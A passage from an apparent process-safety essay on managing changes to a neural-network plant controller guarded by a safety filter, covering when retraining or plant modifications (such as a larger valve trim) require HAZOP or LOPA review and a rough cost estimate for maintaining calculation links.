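| Retraining on recent data | The rate of filter takeovers; any proof about the network | Replay past upsets in a simulator and repeat the proof |
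| New objective, such as more reward for throughput | The operating points that the HAZOP team reviewed | Show the team the new operating points |
| New input, such as the trip's transmitter | The trip's independence from the controller | Revise the LOPA |

A vendor could argue that a retrained network is a replacement in kind, because the filter makes every version obey the same constraints. The argument is fairly convincing if the LOPA assumes the worst case, but not if engineers relied on evidence about a particular version, such as a year with few takeovers. Retraining with the same inputs and objective could need only automatic tests and one signature. A new objective or input should go through the full procedure.

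A change to the plant can also make an unchanged AI unsuitable. A network trained with the old trim will open LV-101 too far, because each valve position now passes 50% more liquid. If engineers retrain it and the new version performs badly, they can't simply go back to the old one, which was never tested with the new trim. An approval should therefore cover one version of the AI together with one version of the plant.

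### What upkeep costs

Suppose a plant has 200 changes a year, each change requires 20 links to be checked, and an engineer needs ten minutes per link. The work takes about 670 hours a year and costs about $100,000 at $150 an hour. If a rupture of the low-pressure vessel costs $200 million, the undersized relief valve causes an expected loss of about $100,000 for each year it goes unnoticed. An error that lasts until the next five-yearly revalidation goes unnoticed for two and a half years on average, so its expected loss is about $250,000. Checking the links would therefore pay for itself if it caught one such error every two and a half years that an ordinary review would miss.

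These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the work of creating the links. It is also unclear how often a good review misses an effect like this, since an experienced process engineer may well ask about the relief valve as soon as somebody mentions a larger trim.

Too much upkeep can also make a plant less safe. Mundy warns that a slow review process delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it. Engineers should therefore start with links to the numbers that support trips, relief valves and the filter, and leave the rest to manual review. Each change form should list the calculations that have no links yet, so reviewers know which ones to check themselves.
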